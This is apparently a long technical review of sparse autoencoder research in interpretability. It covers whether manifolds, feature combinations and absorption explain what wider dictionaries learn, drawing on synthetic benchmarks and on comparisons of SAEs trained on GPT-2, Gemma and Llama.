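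If α were as low as 0.07, the formulas for the two regimes would be little use at realistic widths. With β = 0.05, the sum in brackets would reach only about a quarter of its final value after a million features. Brill shows that when the exponents are close together, or both small, the number of features found grows roughly as N divided by its logarithm. A hundredfold wider SAE would then find about 70 times as many features, and that growth is hard to distinguish from the discrete case.

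### What a circle implies about β

We can calculate β directly for an idealised circle. Place n latents evenly around a circle of radius 1, and let only the nearest one fire for each point. If a point is φ radians from its latent, the best reconstruction leaves a squared error of sin²φ, or about φ². No point is more than π/n away from a latent, and averaging φ² over that range gives a mean squared error of about

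(π/n)²/3.

This is roughly 0.05 for 8 latents and 0.006 for 24. The calculation is only an illustration and does not describe the SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on a circle, where several latents could fire at once and the loss included a sparsity penalty.

The same pattern appears if two neighbouring latents are allowed to fire together. They can then rebuild every point between them exactly, so the loss consists only of the penalty, which on average exceeds λ by about λ(π/n)²/3. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.127 for 4 latents, 0.105 for 8 and 0.101 for 24. This is consistent with what Michaud and colleagues saw in training, where the circle could hold dozens of latents but the gains were slight.

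In both versions, the part of the loss that extra latents can remove shrinks as 1/n². Only this part affects the allocation, because the floor is the same however the latents are divided. The circle's β is therefore 2, well above every estimate of α. The circle may take up a few dozen latents, but it can't use most of a very wide SAE.

Manifolds with more dimensions can absorb more latents. Brill gives a general rule for the error when an m-dimensional manifold is divided into n pieces and each piece is approximated by one constant value, much as a single latent direction stands for a whole stretch of the circle. The error typically falls as n^(−2/m), so β is 2/m. For β to be below an α of 0.7, the manifold needs at least three dimensions, and for an α of 0.34 it needs at least six. A line of years or a ring of weekdays has only one. A curve that bends through many dimensions of activation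 space is longer and takes more latents to cover, but its β is still 2 once the pieces are small.

The β of 0.05 in the example above is close to the slopes that Michaud and colleagues measured on artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions. Those slopes include the floor, so they understate β. For a surface with seven coordinates, Brill's rule gives a β of 2/7. With α = 0.7, a hundredfold wider SAE would then find about 33 times as many features instead of 17. That is still a serious loss of efficiency, but only common features with many dimensions would cause it.

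### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption of perpendicular subspaces contradicts superposition, in which features overlap and their squared errors no longer simply add. For example, if two missing features each contribute an error of length 1 and the cosine between their directions is 0.1, the total squared error is 2.2 instead of 2. Corrections of this size wouldn't change the exponents much, but the model also ignores the interference that overlap causes in the encoder.

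The assumption that each latent serves one feature matters more, because it rules out the combination reading from the start. To add combinations back, we can consider two features in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 and its own latent. A combined latent, like the "red-and-green" one, would reduce the penalty by 0.59λ, from 2λ to 1.41λ, each time the pair occurs.

With λ = 0.1, that saving is 0.059, compared with 0.9 for each occurrence of a newly found feature. The combined latent is therefore the better use of width if the pair occurs more than about 15 times as often as the next feature on the list. Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of tokens, 1% of tokens come from physics texts, and the two are independent. The pair then occurs once in 2,000 tokens, so a latent for "the" in physics would take priority over any new feature rarer than about once in 31,000 tokens.

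As an SAE grows, the next undiscovered feature becomes rarer, and more pairs meet this condition. Combinations could therefore slow the discovery of features much as manifolds do, even if every feature in the model is discrete. An estimate of how many features a wide SAE misses would not be enough alone to tell whether combinations or manifolds were responsible.

Absorption breaks the same assumption in another way. If every text about dogs is also about animals, an SAE may learn an "animal" latent that doesn't activate on text about dogs, and a "dog" latent that includes the animal direction and so represents both features.

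The allocation model also assumes that training finds the best solution. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 256 discrete features in 64 dimensions. For an SAE with 256 latents, the allocation model predicts one latent per feature. None of 200 SAEs recovered all the features. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more standard procedure, also failed to do so, though a third of these had only 128 latents, too few to give each feature its own latent.

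The first 200 SAEs reconstructed their inputs nearly perfectly, but their latents fired about 10 to 28 times as often as the true features occurred. At one setting, doubling the width from 256 to 512 raised the share of features with a closely matching latent from 0.1% to 3.6%. This failure to match the true features occurred even when all the features were independent, so unusually frequent combinations of features can't explain it.

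The conditions were demanding because about eight features were typically present at once in only 64 dimensions, which is dense for an experiment of this kind, and their directions necessarily overlapped. Plascencia does not conclude that training missed the lowest possible loss, because a simple encoder may be unable to produce the codes that the theory assumes. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer the number of features found directly from an optimal allocation.

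### Capture, shattering and dilution

The allocation model gives the number of latents that represent a manifold, but not how they represent it together. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, starting from the number of dimensions the manifold spans, here called d. This can exceed the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the manifold. Circles and helices both need only one coordinate, but a circle spans two dimensions and a helix spans three.

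An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of at most d latents can reconstruct every point on it to within a small error ε. As a point moves along the manifold, the strengths of these latents change, but the group stays the same.

In the opposite arrangement, shattering, many latents together cover the manifold, and each fires only in its own region. For example, 24 latents that each cover 15 degrees would shatter a circle.

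In dilution, there are also many more latents than dimensions, but several fire at each point and their regions overlap heavily. For example, a circle might have 24 latents, six of which fire at any one point. Moving slightly along the circle would replace one of the six. Bhalla and colleagues consider this the hardest case to interpret, because neither a single latent nor a small fixed group corresponds to anything simple. They found that SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B were mostly in this state.

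They fit an Ising model, a tool from statistical physics, to tell the arrangements apart. For each pair of latents, the model estimates whether the two tend to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for the activity of all other latents. Capture gives positive links throughout the group, shattering gives mostly negative links, and dilution gives a mixture.

The definition of capture is strict for ordinary SAEs, whose latents can't be negative. Two perpendicular latents can reach only a quarter of a circle centred on zero. An offset could shift the whole circle into their range, but it would also shift every token on which the feature is absent. Covering the whole circle without an offset takes four latents, pointing up, down, left and right. This solution doesn't count as capture, although it is nearly as short a description as two directions and an angle.

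Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Suppose that an SAE's dictionary contains d latents whose directions span the manifold's subspace. Suppose also that no two latents in the whole dictionary have directions with a cosine above μ, ignoring its sign, and that

μ < 1/(2d − 1).

If the SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error, an idealised procedure for choosing latents from its dictionary will capture the manifold with an error of about the same size. This requires μ to be below 1/3 for a circle and below 1/11 for a manifold that spans six dimensions.

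The proof compares two codes for the same point, the sparse code and one that uses only the d spanning latents. Both reconstruct the point almost exactly, so subtracting one from the other gives a combination of latents that sums to nearly zero. Latents with such different directions can't cancel one another unless the weight on latents outside the group is tiny, so the procedure can drop those latents with little effect on the reconstruction.

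This shows that latents with single directions can in principle represent a manifold compactly. It is only weak evidence about whether training will produce such a dictionary, because the theorem assumes that the right latents already exist. The theorem also excludes tiling in advance, since 24 latents around a circle would give neighbouring directions a cosine of 0.97, nearly three times the theorem's limit. Even the solution with four latents fails the condition, because "up" and "down" point in exactly opposite directions. The idealised procedure also picks latents one at a time, checking the remaining error after each choice, whereas a real encoder computes them all in a single step.

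### When too few latents can fire together

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a result in the other direction. They consider a feature that spans d dimensions and has a fixed strength, here set to 1. If at most k latents may fire together and k is smaller than d, then rebuilding every value of the feature to within an error ε takes at least

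C × (1/ε)^((d−k)/k)

latents, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. The number grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. Once k reaches d, a set of d latents is enough for perfect reconstruction if latents can be negative, and 2d are enough if they can't.

The exponent can be derived with a counting argument. Any k latents span a flat k-dimensional slice of the feature's space, and the share of the feature's values within ε of that slice is roughly ε^(d−k). A dictionary of n latents has at most about n^k groups of k, so covering all the values requires n^k × ε^(d−k) to be at least some constant. Solving for n gives the formula.

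For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many latents. This agrees with the calculation above, where the squared error fell as 1/n². Features with more dimensions need many more latents for the same reduction, as in this example with d = 6.

| Latents that may fire together | Exponent | Growth in the minimum number of latents when the error falls tenfold |
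|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100,000 times |
| 2 | 2 | 100 times |
| 3 | 1 | 10 times |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 times |
| 6 or more | none | No growth |

The theorem applies only to features whose values fill a patch of their space in every direction, which a curve winding through six dimensions does not do. With one latent active at a time, the number of latents needed to cover such a curve grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many dimensions it spans. The huge numbers in the table therefore do not apply to a sequence such as the years.

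Real SAEs also allow far more than six latents to fire on each token, although these have to represent all the features present. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the theorem to several features in superposition, but only when the total number of active latents is smaller than d. For an SAE with 64 active latents per token, the extended theorem would cover only features that span more than 64 dimensions. The extended version also adds noise and interference to the permitted error. If 20 features are present and the overlap between their subspaces can reach 0.01, interference alone adds 0.2, and requiring a more exact reconstruction hardly raises the bound. The theorem therefore shows that splitting is unavoidable when an SAE can use only a few latents at a time for a feature, but it doesn't establish that commonly used SAEs are limited in this way.

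A separate proof in the same paper shows that the L1 penalty can encourage splitting even when there is no limit on how many latents fire together. Suppose a feature fills a circle and the SAE has two perpendicular latents that may be positive or negative. These can reconstruct every point exactly, but the penalty shrinks them. Dalili and Mahdavi use a loss that halves the squared error, so with λ = 0.1 each latent is 0.1 too small. Where both are positive, the reconstruction error points along the diagonal and has length 0.14. Slightly activating a new diagonal latent reduces the error term at a rate of 0.14 and raises the penalty at a rate of only 0.1, so the total loss falls.

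The same holds for any direction in the feature's subspace that isn't already in the basis. Dalili and Mahdavi take this as a reason to design SAEs that select whole groups of directions at once. They note that the proof covers only the L1 penalty, and only codes that are optimal for each input.

Their argument works at each strength separately, as long as λ is small enough, so it should also hold for a feature whose strength varies. Yet the SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on such features stopped at about two latents per dimension. The encoder may explain the discrepancy. Suppose a latent fires only when the activation's component along its direction exceeds 0.92. On a circle of radius 1, it fires on one eighth of the circle. At radius 2, the same threshold lets it fire on more than a third of the circle, and at radius 0.5 it never fires.

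A fixed threshold therefore can't produce narrow tiles at every strength. JumpReLU SAEs also have fixed thresholds, and Michaud and colleagues saw the same levelling off with them. TopK SAEs instead rank latents against each other. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling an activation vector doubles every latent's value and leaves the ranking unchanged. A TopK SAE with only a few active latents could thus keep tiling a manifold whose strength varies, where ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs would stop.

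## Experiments on artificial data where the true features are known

Artificial data lets researchers check an SAE's latents against a list of the true features, which nobody has for a language model. They choose the features, add them together into activation vectors, train an SAE on those vectors and compare its latents with the features they chose. This shows what an SAE does to a manifold, but not whether language models contain many manifolds.

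### SAEs trained on a single shape

Michaud and colleagues gave each SAE only one feature to learn, so all of its latents were available for that feature. In the first set of experiments, the feature's values were points on a hollow sphere of radius 1. The researchers varied the sphere's dimension and the SAE's width, and trained each SAE for 12,000 steps with λ = 0.1. The resulting losses give the curve L(n) used in their allocation model.

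On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents gave a β of roughly 0.05.

Tiling can reduce the penalty much more on a high-dimensional sphere than on a circle, where the reduction is only about a fifth. On a sphere in eight-dimensional space, 16 latents along the axes incur a penalty of about 2.33λ, because a typical point has a sizeable component along most axes. Tiling can reduce this penalty by more than half.

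The saving also takes far more latents. Twenty-four latents evenly spaced around a circle put every point within 7.5 degrees of a latent. With 10,000 latents in random directions in eight dimensions, a typical point is still about 20 degrees from the nearest one, so adding more latents still helps.

### Why varying strength stops the tiling

Michaud and colleagues saw the levelling off at about two latents per dimension when they let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2. They think these latents probably form opposite pairs, one pair for each axis.

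With a fixed threshold, the width of a latent's tile changes with the strength, and a narrow ReLU latent also gives the wrong value for the strength. Suppose the latent subtracts 0.9 from the activation's component along its direction. At strength 1, a point exactly in that direction leaves 0.1 after the subtraction, so the encoder has to multiply by ten to get the correct value of 1. At strength 2, the same latent gives 11 instead of 2.

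A latent is correct at every strength only if it subtracts nothing, and it then fires on half of all directions. The natural solution is therefore two opposite latents per axis.

JumpReLU latents avoid the scaling problem because their threshold doesn't reduce their value, but they still fire on a wide range of directions when the input is strong. To fire on an input of strength 0.5, a latent needs a threshold of at most 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires on every input of strength 2 within about 75 degrees of its direction, or 42% of a circle.

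If real features behave like this, manifolds can't use up all the latents in a large SAE. A thousand common manifolds spanning six dimensions each would need about 12,000 latents, just over 1% of an SAE with a million. The rest could represent rarer features. For this reason, Michaud and colleagues say the result is probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

### Which case real activations resemble

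The main reason to expect a feature's strength to vary is theoretical. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah gives an account of manifolds in which distance from zero represents a feature's strength. Michaud and colleagues add that Engels and colleagues saw this variation in a real model.

The amount of variation in strength also matters, and the experiments tested only constant strength and a fourfold range. If a feature's strength stays between 0.9 and 1.1, a JumpReLU latent that fires across this range can be as narrow as 35 degrees on either side. Only about five separate tiles of that width fit on a circle, but in eight dimensions each covers less than half a percent of the sphere, which leaves room for hundreds. Modest variation in strength might therefore not prevent extensive tiling of high-dimensional manifolds.

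Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in real SAEs. Latents that finely tile a manifold should have neighbours that point in almost the same direction. In Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2, latents were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but very few were extremely close. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97.

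Michaud and colleagues examined the latents with very close neighbours in an SAE with about 262,000 latents. Each one's neighbour did not fire once in over 250 million tokens, so the two can't be tiling anything together. Many of the latents that do fire in these pairs respond to single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold during training before the sparsity penalty stopped one latent in each pair from firing. An SAE for InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, had more latents with very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

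This check works much better for curves than for higher-dimensional manifolds, which could absorb the most latents. If 24 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97. With 10,000 latents in random directions in eight dimensions, the typical cosine between nearest neighbours is about 0.94, and even spacing would make it lower. The Gemma Scope results are therefore evidence against very fine tiling of simple curves, but an SAE could have thousands of latents on a higher-dimensional manifold without producing many pairs above 0.97.

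### Shapes that ripple through extra dimensions

Michaud and colleagues leave open what happens when a manifold with few coordinates curves through many dimensions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured an example in InceptionV1, which represents the orientation of curved lines. Orientation is a single angle, so a circle in two dimensions could represent it.

They found that the representation instead spreads over several planes. As a curved line turns through 360 degrees, the representation circles once in the first plane, twice in the second and three times in the third. These planes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. In a control with only the plain circle and random noise, each extra loop accounted for just 0.04% of the variance, so the extra loops are not an artefact of the measurement.

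If the rule of two latents per dimension also holds for rippled shapes, these three planes would need 12 latents instead of four. That is still few, but ripples also move nearby points further apart. Orientations 30 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.87 on a plain circle, but about 0.68 with the three loops that Fel and colleagues measured.

Latents can then be narrower even if the strength varies. Over the same fourfold range of strengths, a JumpReLU latent on this curve could cover about 51 degrees on either side instead of 75. Stronger ripples would allow even narrower latents, so they could weaken the main argument against runaway tiling. But a rippled curve has only one coordinate, so the gains from finer tiling would still shrink quickly.

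### Forty-eight shapes in one space

Activations contain several features at once, but the experiments on single shapes include only one. Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark with eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, 48 in all, scaled them to the same average size and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation vector is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these vectors.

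They varied k, the number of latents active on each vector, from 3 to 25. To score an SAE, they took as many latents as a shape has dimensions and measured how much of the shape's variance those latents could reconstruct. A high score means that a small, fixed group of latents spans the shape, which they call capture.

The score peaked near k = 4. With fewer active latents, the SAE represented each shape with latents it also used for unrelated shapes. At k = 3, four shapes are present, so at least one must share a latent or have none. With more active latents, many redundant ones fired at each point and diluted the representation.

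A peak at k = 4 is surprising because it allows only one active latent for each shape present. The shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so representing four of them exactly would usually take about ten active latents. The best score at k = 4 therefore doesn't mean the SAE captured every shape well. Bhalla and colleagues' other measure, based on which latents fire together, gave the clearest groups at k between about 8 and 16, which fits the estimate of ten better. Fel and colleagues expect tiling when k is small, because one latent per region uses fewer of the k active latents than a full set of axes.

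An SAE also has more spare capacity on this benchmark than it would on a language model. Together, the 48 shapes span 126 dimensions, so they could fit into 128 with almost no overlap. Two latents for each of those 126 dimensions would use 252 of the 512 available, or about half. An SAE can therefore do some tiling without missing any of the shapes, so the benchmark tests how latents represent a manifold but doesn't test whether manifolds crowd out rare features.

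### Inferring groups from which latents fire together

Even when an SAE doesn't capture a shape, its latents might still reveal the shape as a group. Bhalla and colleagues look for such groups with their Ising model. They record each latent as s = +1 when it fires and s = −1 when it doesn't, and give each pattern of firing a probability proportional to

exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents).

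The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between latents i and j. For example, a coupling of −0.5 means that the odds of one latent firing are about seven times lower when the other fires, if all the remaining latents stay the same.

This last condition is the advantage over ordinary correlation. Suppose latents A and B have a coupling of 1, as do B and C, but A and C have no direct link. If every h is zero, A and C still have a correlation of 0.58, because both tend to fire with B. The Ising model can give A and C a coupling of zero despite this correlation.

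Bhalla and colleagues fit the model by finding the couplings that best predict whether each latent fires from the activity of all the others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings. They then run a standard clustering algorithm on the sizes of the couplings, ignoring their signs so that it can find both captured and tiled shapes. Finally, they check whether the latents' values in each group vary mainly along a few dimensions.

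On the artificial data, the resulting groups matched the true shapes, and reconstructions from each group had the right form. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of this work, reports in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* that the approach also finds manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B.

The benchmark is an easy test in some respects. It draws the four shapes at random, so no two of them tend to occur together. Each shape also appears in one vector out of 12, so there are many examples of its latents firing. There would be far fewer for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens. An SAE with 32,768 latents also has more than 500 million possible pairs of latents.

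The set-up itself also creates some exclusion. A TopK SAE has exactly k active latents, so each one that fires leaves one fewer place for the others. Similarly, each example contains exactly four shapes, so a given shape is present 8.3% of the time overall but only 6.4% of the time when another given shape is present. These effects are weak and spread over all pairs, so they probably don't create false groups by themselves, but they mean that a slightly negative coupling is not evidence of tiling.

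### Exclusion does not prove a manifold

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces artificial data with many mutually exclusive features and no manifolds. The data has 16,384 features, each a single direction in a 768-dimensional space. Of these, 10,880 form trees in which a general feature such as "animal" has more specific ones such as "dog" and "bird" below it. A specific feature can occur only with its parent, and features with the same parent never occur together.

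An SAE that learned these features perfectly would have families of latents in which at most one is active whenever their parent is present. An Ising model should give these latents negative couplings, and the clustering step could then group them as it would group latents that tile a manifold. Running the method on these data would show how often this happens. Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark can't show this because none of its shapes are mutually exclusive.

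Their final check only partly solves the problem. If 24 latents tile a circle without overlapping, exactly one fires at each point, so their values vary along as many dimensions as those of 24 mutually exclusive categories, and the check could reject both the circle and the categories. With only four latents, the values can't vary along more than four dimensions, so the check could accept both.

The directions of the latents also help distinguish a manifold from discrete features. The 24 latents that tile a circle all lie in one plane, whereas latents for 24 unrelated categories normally would not. But discrete features can also lie in a plane, as the weekdays do.

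Graded overlap is better evidence. Suppose each of the 24 latents around a circle covers 40 degrees. Neighbours are 15 degrees apart, so each latent shares about 63% of its range with the next, 25% with the one after that and nothing with those further away. From these overlaps alone, one could order the latents and find that they form a ring. Latents for mutually exclusive categories would not overlap at all, so they could not be ordered this way.

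Discrete features can occasionally produce graded overlap too. Texts about Spain often mention Portugal or France but less often Poland, so latents for countries might overlap in rough geographical order. Inferring a continuous manifold from graded overlap would therefore still require tests of the points in between.

### Benchmarks that mix shapes with discrete features

Two benchmarks from 2026 combine both kinds of feature. Fel and colleagues placed 64 one-dimensional features and 64 curved or flat shapes in a 128-dimensional space, with four present at a time. They compared a TopK SAE with designs whose basic unit is a small block of directions instead of a single latent. Even when the SAE could use as many latents for each feature as the feature had dimensions, it recovered only about 53% of the variance, compared with 93% to 97% for the block designs.

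Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, built a similar mixture and tested what happens when unrelated features tend to occur together. Unmodified SAE latents recovered 36% of the variance on average, partly because one direction can capture at most half of a circle's variance. After training, grouping the latents by their firing patterns raised recovery to 60% with one method and 65% with another.

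When the features were correlated, those figures fell to 41% and 59%, because the methods grouped features that occur together as if they were parts of one manifold. The blocks stayed at 77%. Neither grouping method was an Ising model, though the better one, like an Ising model, is designed to remove indirect correlations. Jerpelea and Ananthram had earlier tried Ising-style grouping on SAEs for real vision models "without great success". Real features often occur together, so good results on independent artificial features may overstate how well such grouping works in practice.

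Neither benchmark can test whether manifolds keep an SAE from finding rare features. In Fel and colleagues' data, each feature occurs in about one vector out of 32, so none is rare. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features with base frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%, and its recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, but all of the features are discrete, so it has no manifolds.

| Benchmark | Shapes with several dimensions | One-dimensional features | Features present at once | Frequencies |
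|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 | Always present |
| Bhalla and colleagues | 42 | 6 | 4 | All equal |
| Fel and colleagues | 64 | 64 | 4 | All equal |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 0 | 16,384 | 34 on average | From 40% down to 0.05% |

SynthSAEBench shows that SAE latents can be inaccurate even when a model has no manifolds, so poor latents in a real model are not enough to show that it has them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent on how well its firing matched its closest true feature, where 1 is a perfect match. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the data contained enough information to identify those features more accurately.

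The same experiments provide some support for the combination reading. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features more correlated, the SAEs reconstructed the data better, but their latents matched the true features slightly less well. They attribute this to latents mixing features that often occur together.

Many of these experiments still use purely discrete data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to test whether common measures of SAE quality agree with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add manifolds to SynthSAEBench but note that SAEs are hard to evaluate on them. One difficulty is that a manifold has no single correct set of latents to compare against.

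Counting latents would avoid that difficulty. One could add 50 common manifolds, each spanning eight dimensions, to the features of SynthSAEBench and train SAEs of increasing width. If the result for single shapes with varying strength holds in a mixture, the manifolds should take about 800 latents however wide the SAE becomes, and the rest should represent discrete features or their combinations. If tiling instead continues without limit, the number of latents on the manifolds should keep rising while thousands of rare features still have none. Repeating the test with different ranges of strength would show how much variation is needed to stop the tiling.

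## What wider dictionaries add in real language models

To see what extra latents do, researchers train SAEs of several widths on the same layer of a language model and compare them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares eight SAEs trained on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Their widths double at each step, from 768 to 98,304. All eight have the same sparsity penalty, and in those with a width of 3,072 or more, an average of 42 to 44 latents are active per token.

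The squared error fell from 2.72 in the narrowest SAE to 1.14 in the widest. The first doubling of width removed 18% of the error and the last only 6%. Diminishing returns like these are consistent with all three readings, so comparing the readings requires examining the new latents themselves.

### Moving latents from one SAE to another

An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so one can add the contribution of a wide SAE's latent to a narrow SAE's output without retraining either. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies something the narrow SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already represents the same thing and the stitched output includes it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

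Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the paper matches each latent in the wide SAE to the most similar decoder direction in the narrow one. When latents were moved from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768, those with a highest cosine similarity below 0.7 mostly lowered the error, and those above 0.7 mostly raised it. The paper therefore uses 0.7 as the dividing line for GPT-2.

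One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the narrow SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent is active, error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs for the narrow SAE, which lacks the latent, compared with 0.29 higher for the wide SAE.

Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the narrow SAE. Leask and colleagues link each reconstruction latent to every narrow latent whose direction has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own, then swap the narrow latents in each linked group for the wide ones all at once. Adding all the novel latents and then making all the swaps gradually turns the narrow SAE into the wide one.

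Additions lower the error and raise L0. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), an earlier account of the work, found that most individual swaps raised the error but lowered L0, while a complete series of swaps lowered both on average. If split latents were just closer approximations to real features, individual swaps should usually lower the error. Instead, they mainly reduce the number of active latents, which fits the manifold and combination readings better. However, a swapped latent may also raise the error because its encoder learned to work alongside different latents.

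### The share of novel latents at each width

In the second-narrowest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel. Adding them to the narrowest SAE cut its error by almost 10%, which is about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so randomness in training explains little of the novelty.

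We can estimate the share at larger widths from a composite SAE that Bussmann and Leask built. They started with the 768 latents of the narrowest SAE, added the novel latents from each wider SAE in turn, and retrained the decoder as they went. The composite had 1,425 latents after they added latents from the SAE of width 1,536, 10,485 after width 12,288, and about 40,200 after width 49,152.

| Widths of the SAEs added | Latents in those SAEs | Latents that were novel | Share |
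|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% |
| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | about 29,700 | 40% |

Their own summary puts the share at about 35%, which does not match their count of 657.

The pathological regime of the allocation model predicts that the share of latents representing new features falls as the dictionary widens. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.05, the share would fall by about a quarter with each doubling, from 43% at a width of 1,536 to about 11% at 49,152. The estimated share was steady instead, which suggests that manifolds were not using up most of the extra latents.

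But a latent with a low cosine is not necessarily new. A latent that mixes two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each and just counts as old, while an equal mix of three has a cosine of 0.58 with each and counts as novel. Tiles on a manifold with many dimensions cause the same problem. If 16 latents along the axes already cover a sphere in eight-dimensional space, a typical extra tile has a cosine of only about 0.63 with the nearest of them.

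Measuring the error would reveal both mistakes, because adding either kind of latent would count something twice. Leask and colleagues show how cosine similarity relates to error for the two narrowest GPT-2 SAEs and for a pair from Gemma Scope with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The similarity threshold for the Gemma pair was 0.4. If the threshold also drops in wide GPT-2 SAEs, a good part of the 40% would not be new.

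### Breaking wide latents into parts

Some reconstruction latents closely matched several narrow latents at once, which looks more like merging than splitting. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a small SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide GPT-2 SAE. This meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and rebuilds each direction from about four of them.

Many of the resulting parts make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words that start with R, among others. The parts can also reflect looser associations. For example, the meta-latents for the Android operating system include mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

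Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to pick that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-latents also resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar width. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Wide latents therefore consist largely of things that a narrow SAE already represents. This is the most direct evidence for the combination reading among the comparisons across widths.

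The meta-SAE also gives a much shorter description of the latents. Specifying the directions of all 49,152 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions takes about 37.7 million numbers. The meta-SAE's description takes about 2.2 million, a seventeenth as many, to specify the meta-latents' directions and, for each latent, four meta-latents and their strengths.

However, the short description accounts for only 55% of the variance among the directions. This is far more than chance, as four entries from a list of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of another random direction. But the remaining 45% could contain what makes each latent specific. For example, "a famous German scientist whose name begins with E" also describes Paul Ehrlich. If the model uses the rest of the direction to recall facts about Einstein, the latent matches a specific feature as well as a combination. The meta-SAE can't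 show whether this happens because it measures only directions, but one could test it by removing the remainder and checking whether the model still gives Einstein's birthplace.

Bussmann and Leask found that the single weekday latent in their narrowest SAE points close to the average of the individual-day latents in their SAE with 49,152 latents. The wider SAE has a latent for each day, as the discrete reading predicts, but it also has three latents that fire on several days.

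### General latents with exceptions

Absorption reduces the penalty as much as a combined latent does, but without an extra latent. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with "a" and another for words that start with "ab", with perpendicular directions. Both are present at strength 1 on the word "about". If the "ab" latent points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct their sum alone, for a penalty of 1.41λ instead of the 2λ incurred when each feature has its own latent. The "a" latent does not activate on "about", even though the word starts with "a".

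The reconstruction is just as good, and nothing in the loss discourages the change. The general latent gains exceptions that do not exist in the model. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate it most strongly would conclude that it detects words starting with "a" and miss the exceptions.

David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied first letters because the correct letter is known for every token. They trained a linear classifier to identify a token's first letter from the activation vector, found the latents that best matched each letter, and looked for tokens that the classifier got right but on which those latents did not fire. For instance, a latent for words starting with S did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word represented the S direction instead. They found absorption across SAEs of many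 sizes and argued that changing the width or sparsity would not be enough to remove it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured the same effect over a wider range of widths, but in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, then embedded 200,000 English words one at a time. For each one- or two-letter beginning, they picked the best latent on half the words and tested it on the other half. The table gives the share of test words on which the Gemini model's general "a" latent fired.

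| Width | Active latents allowed (k) | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

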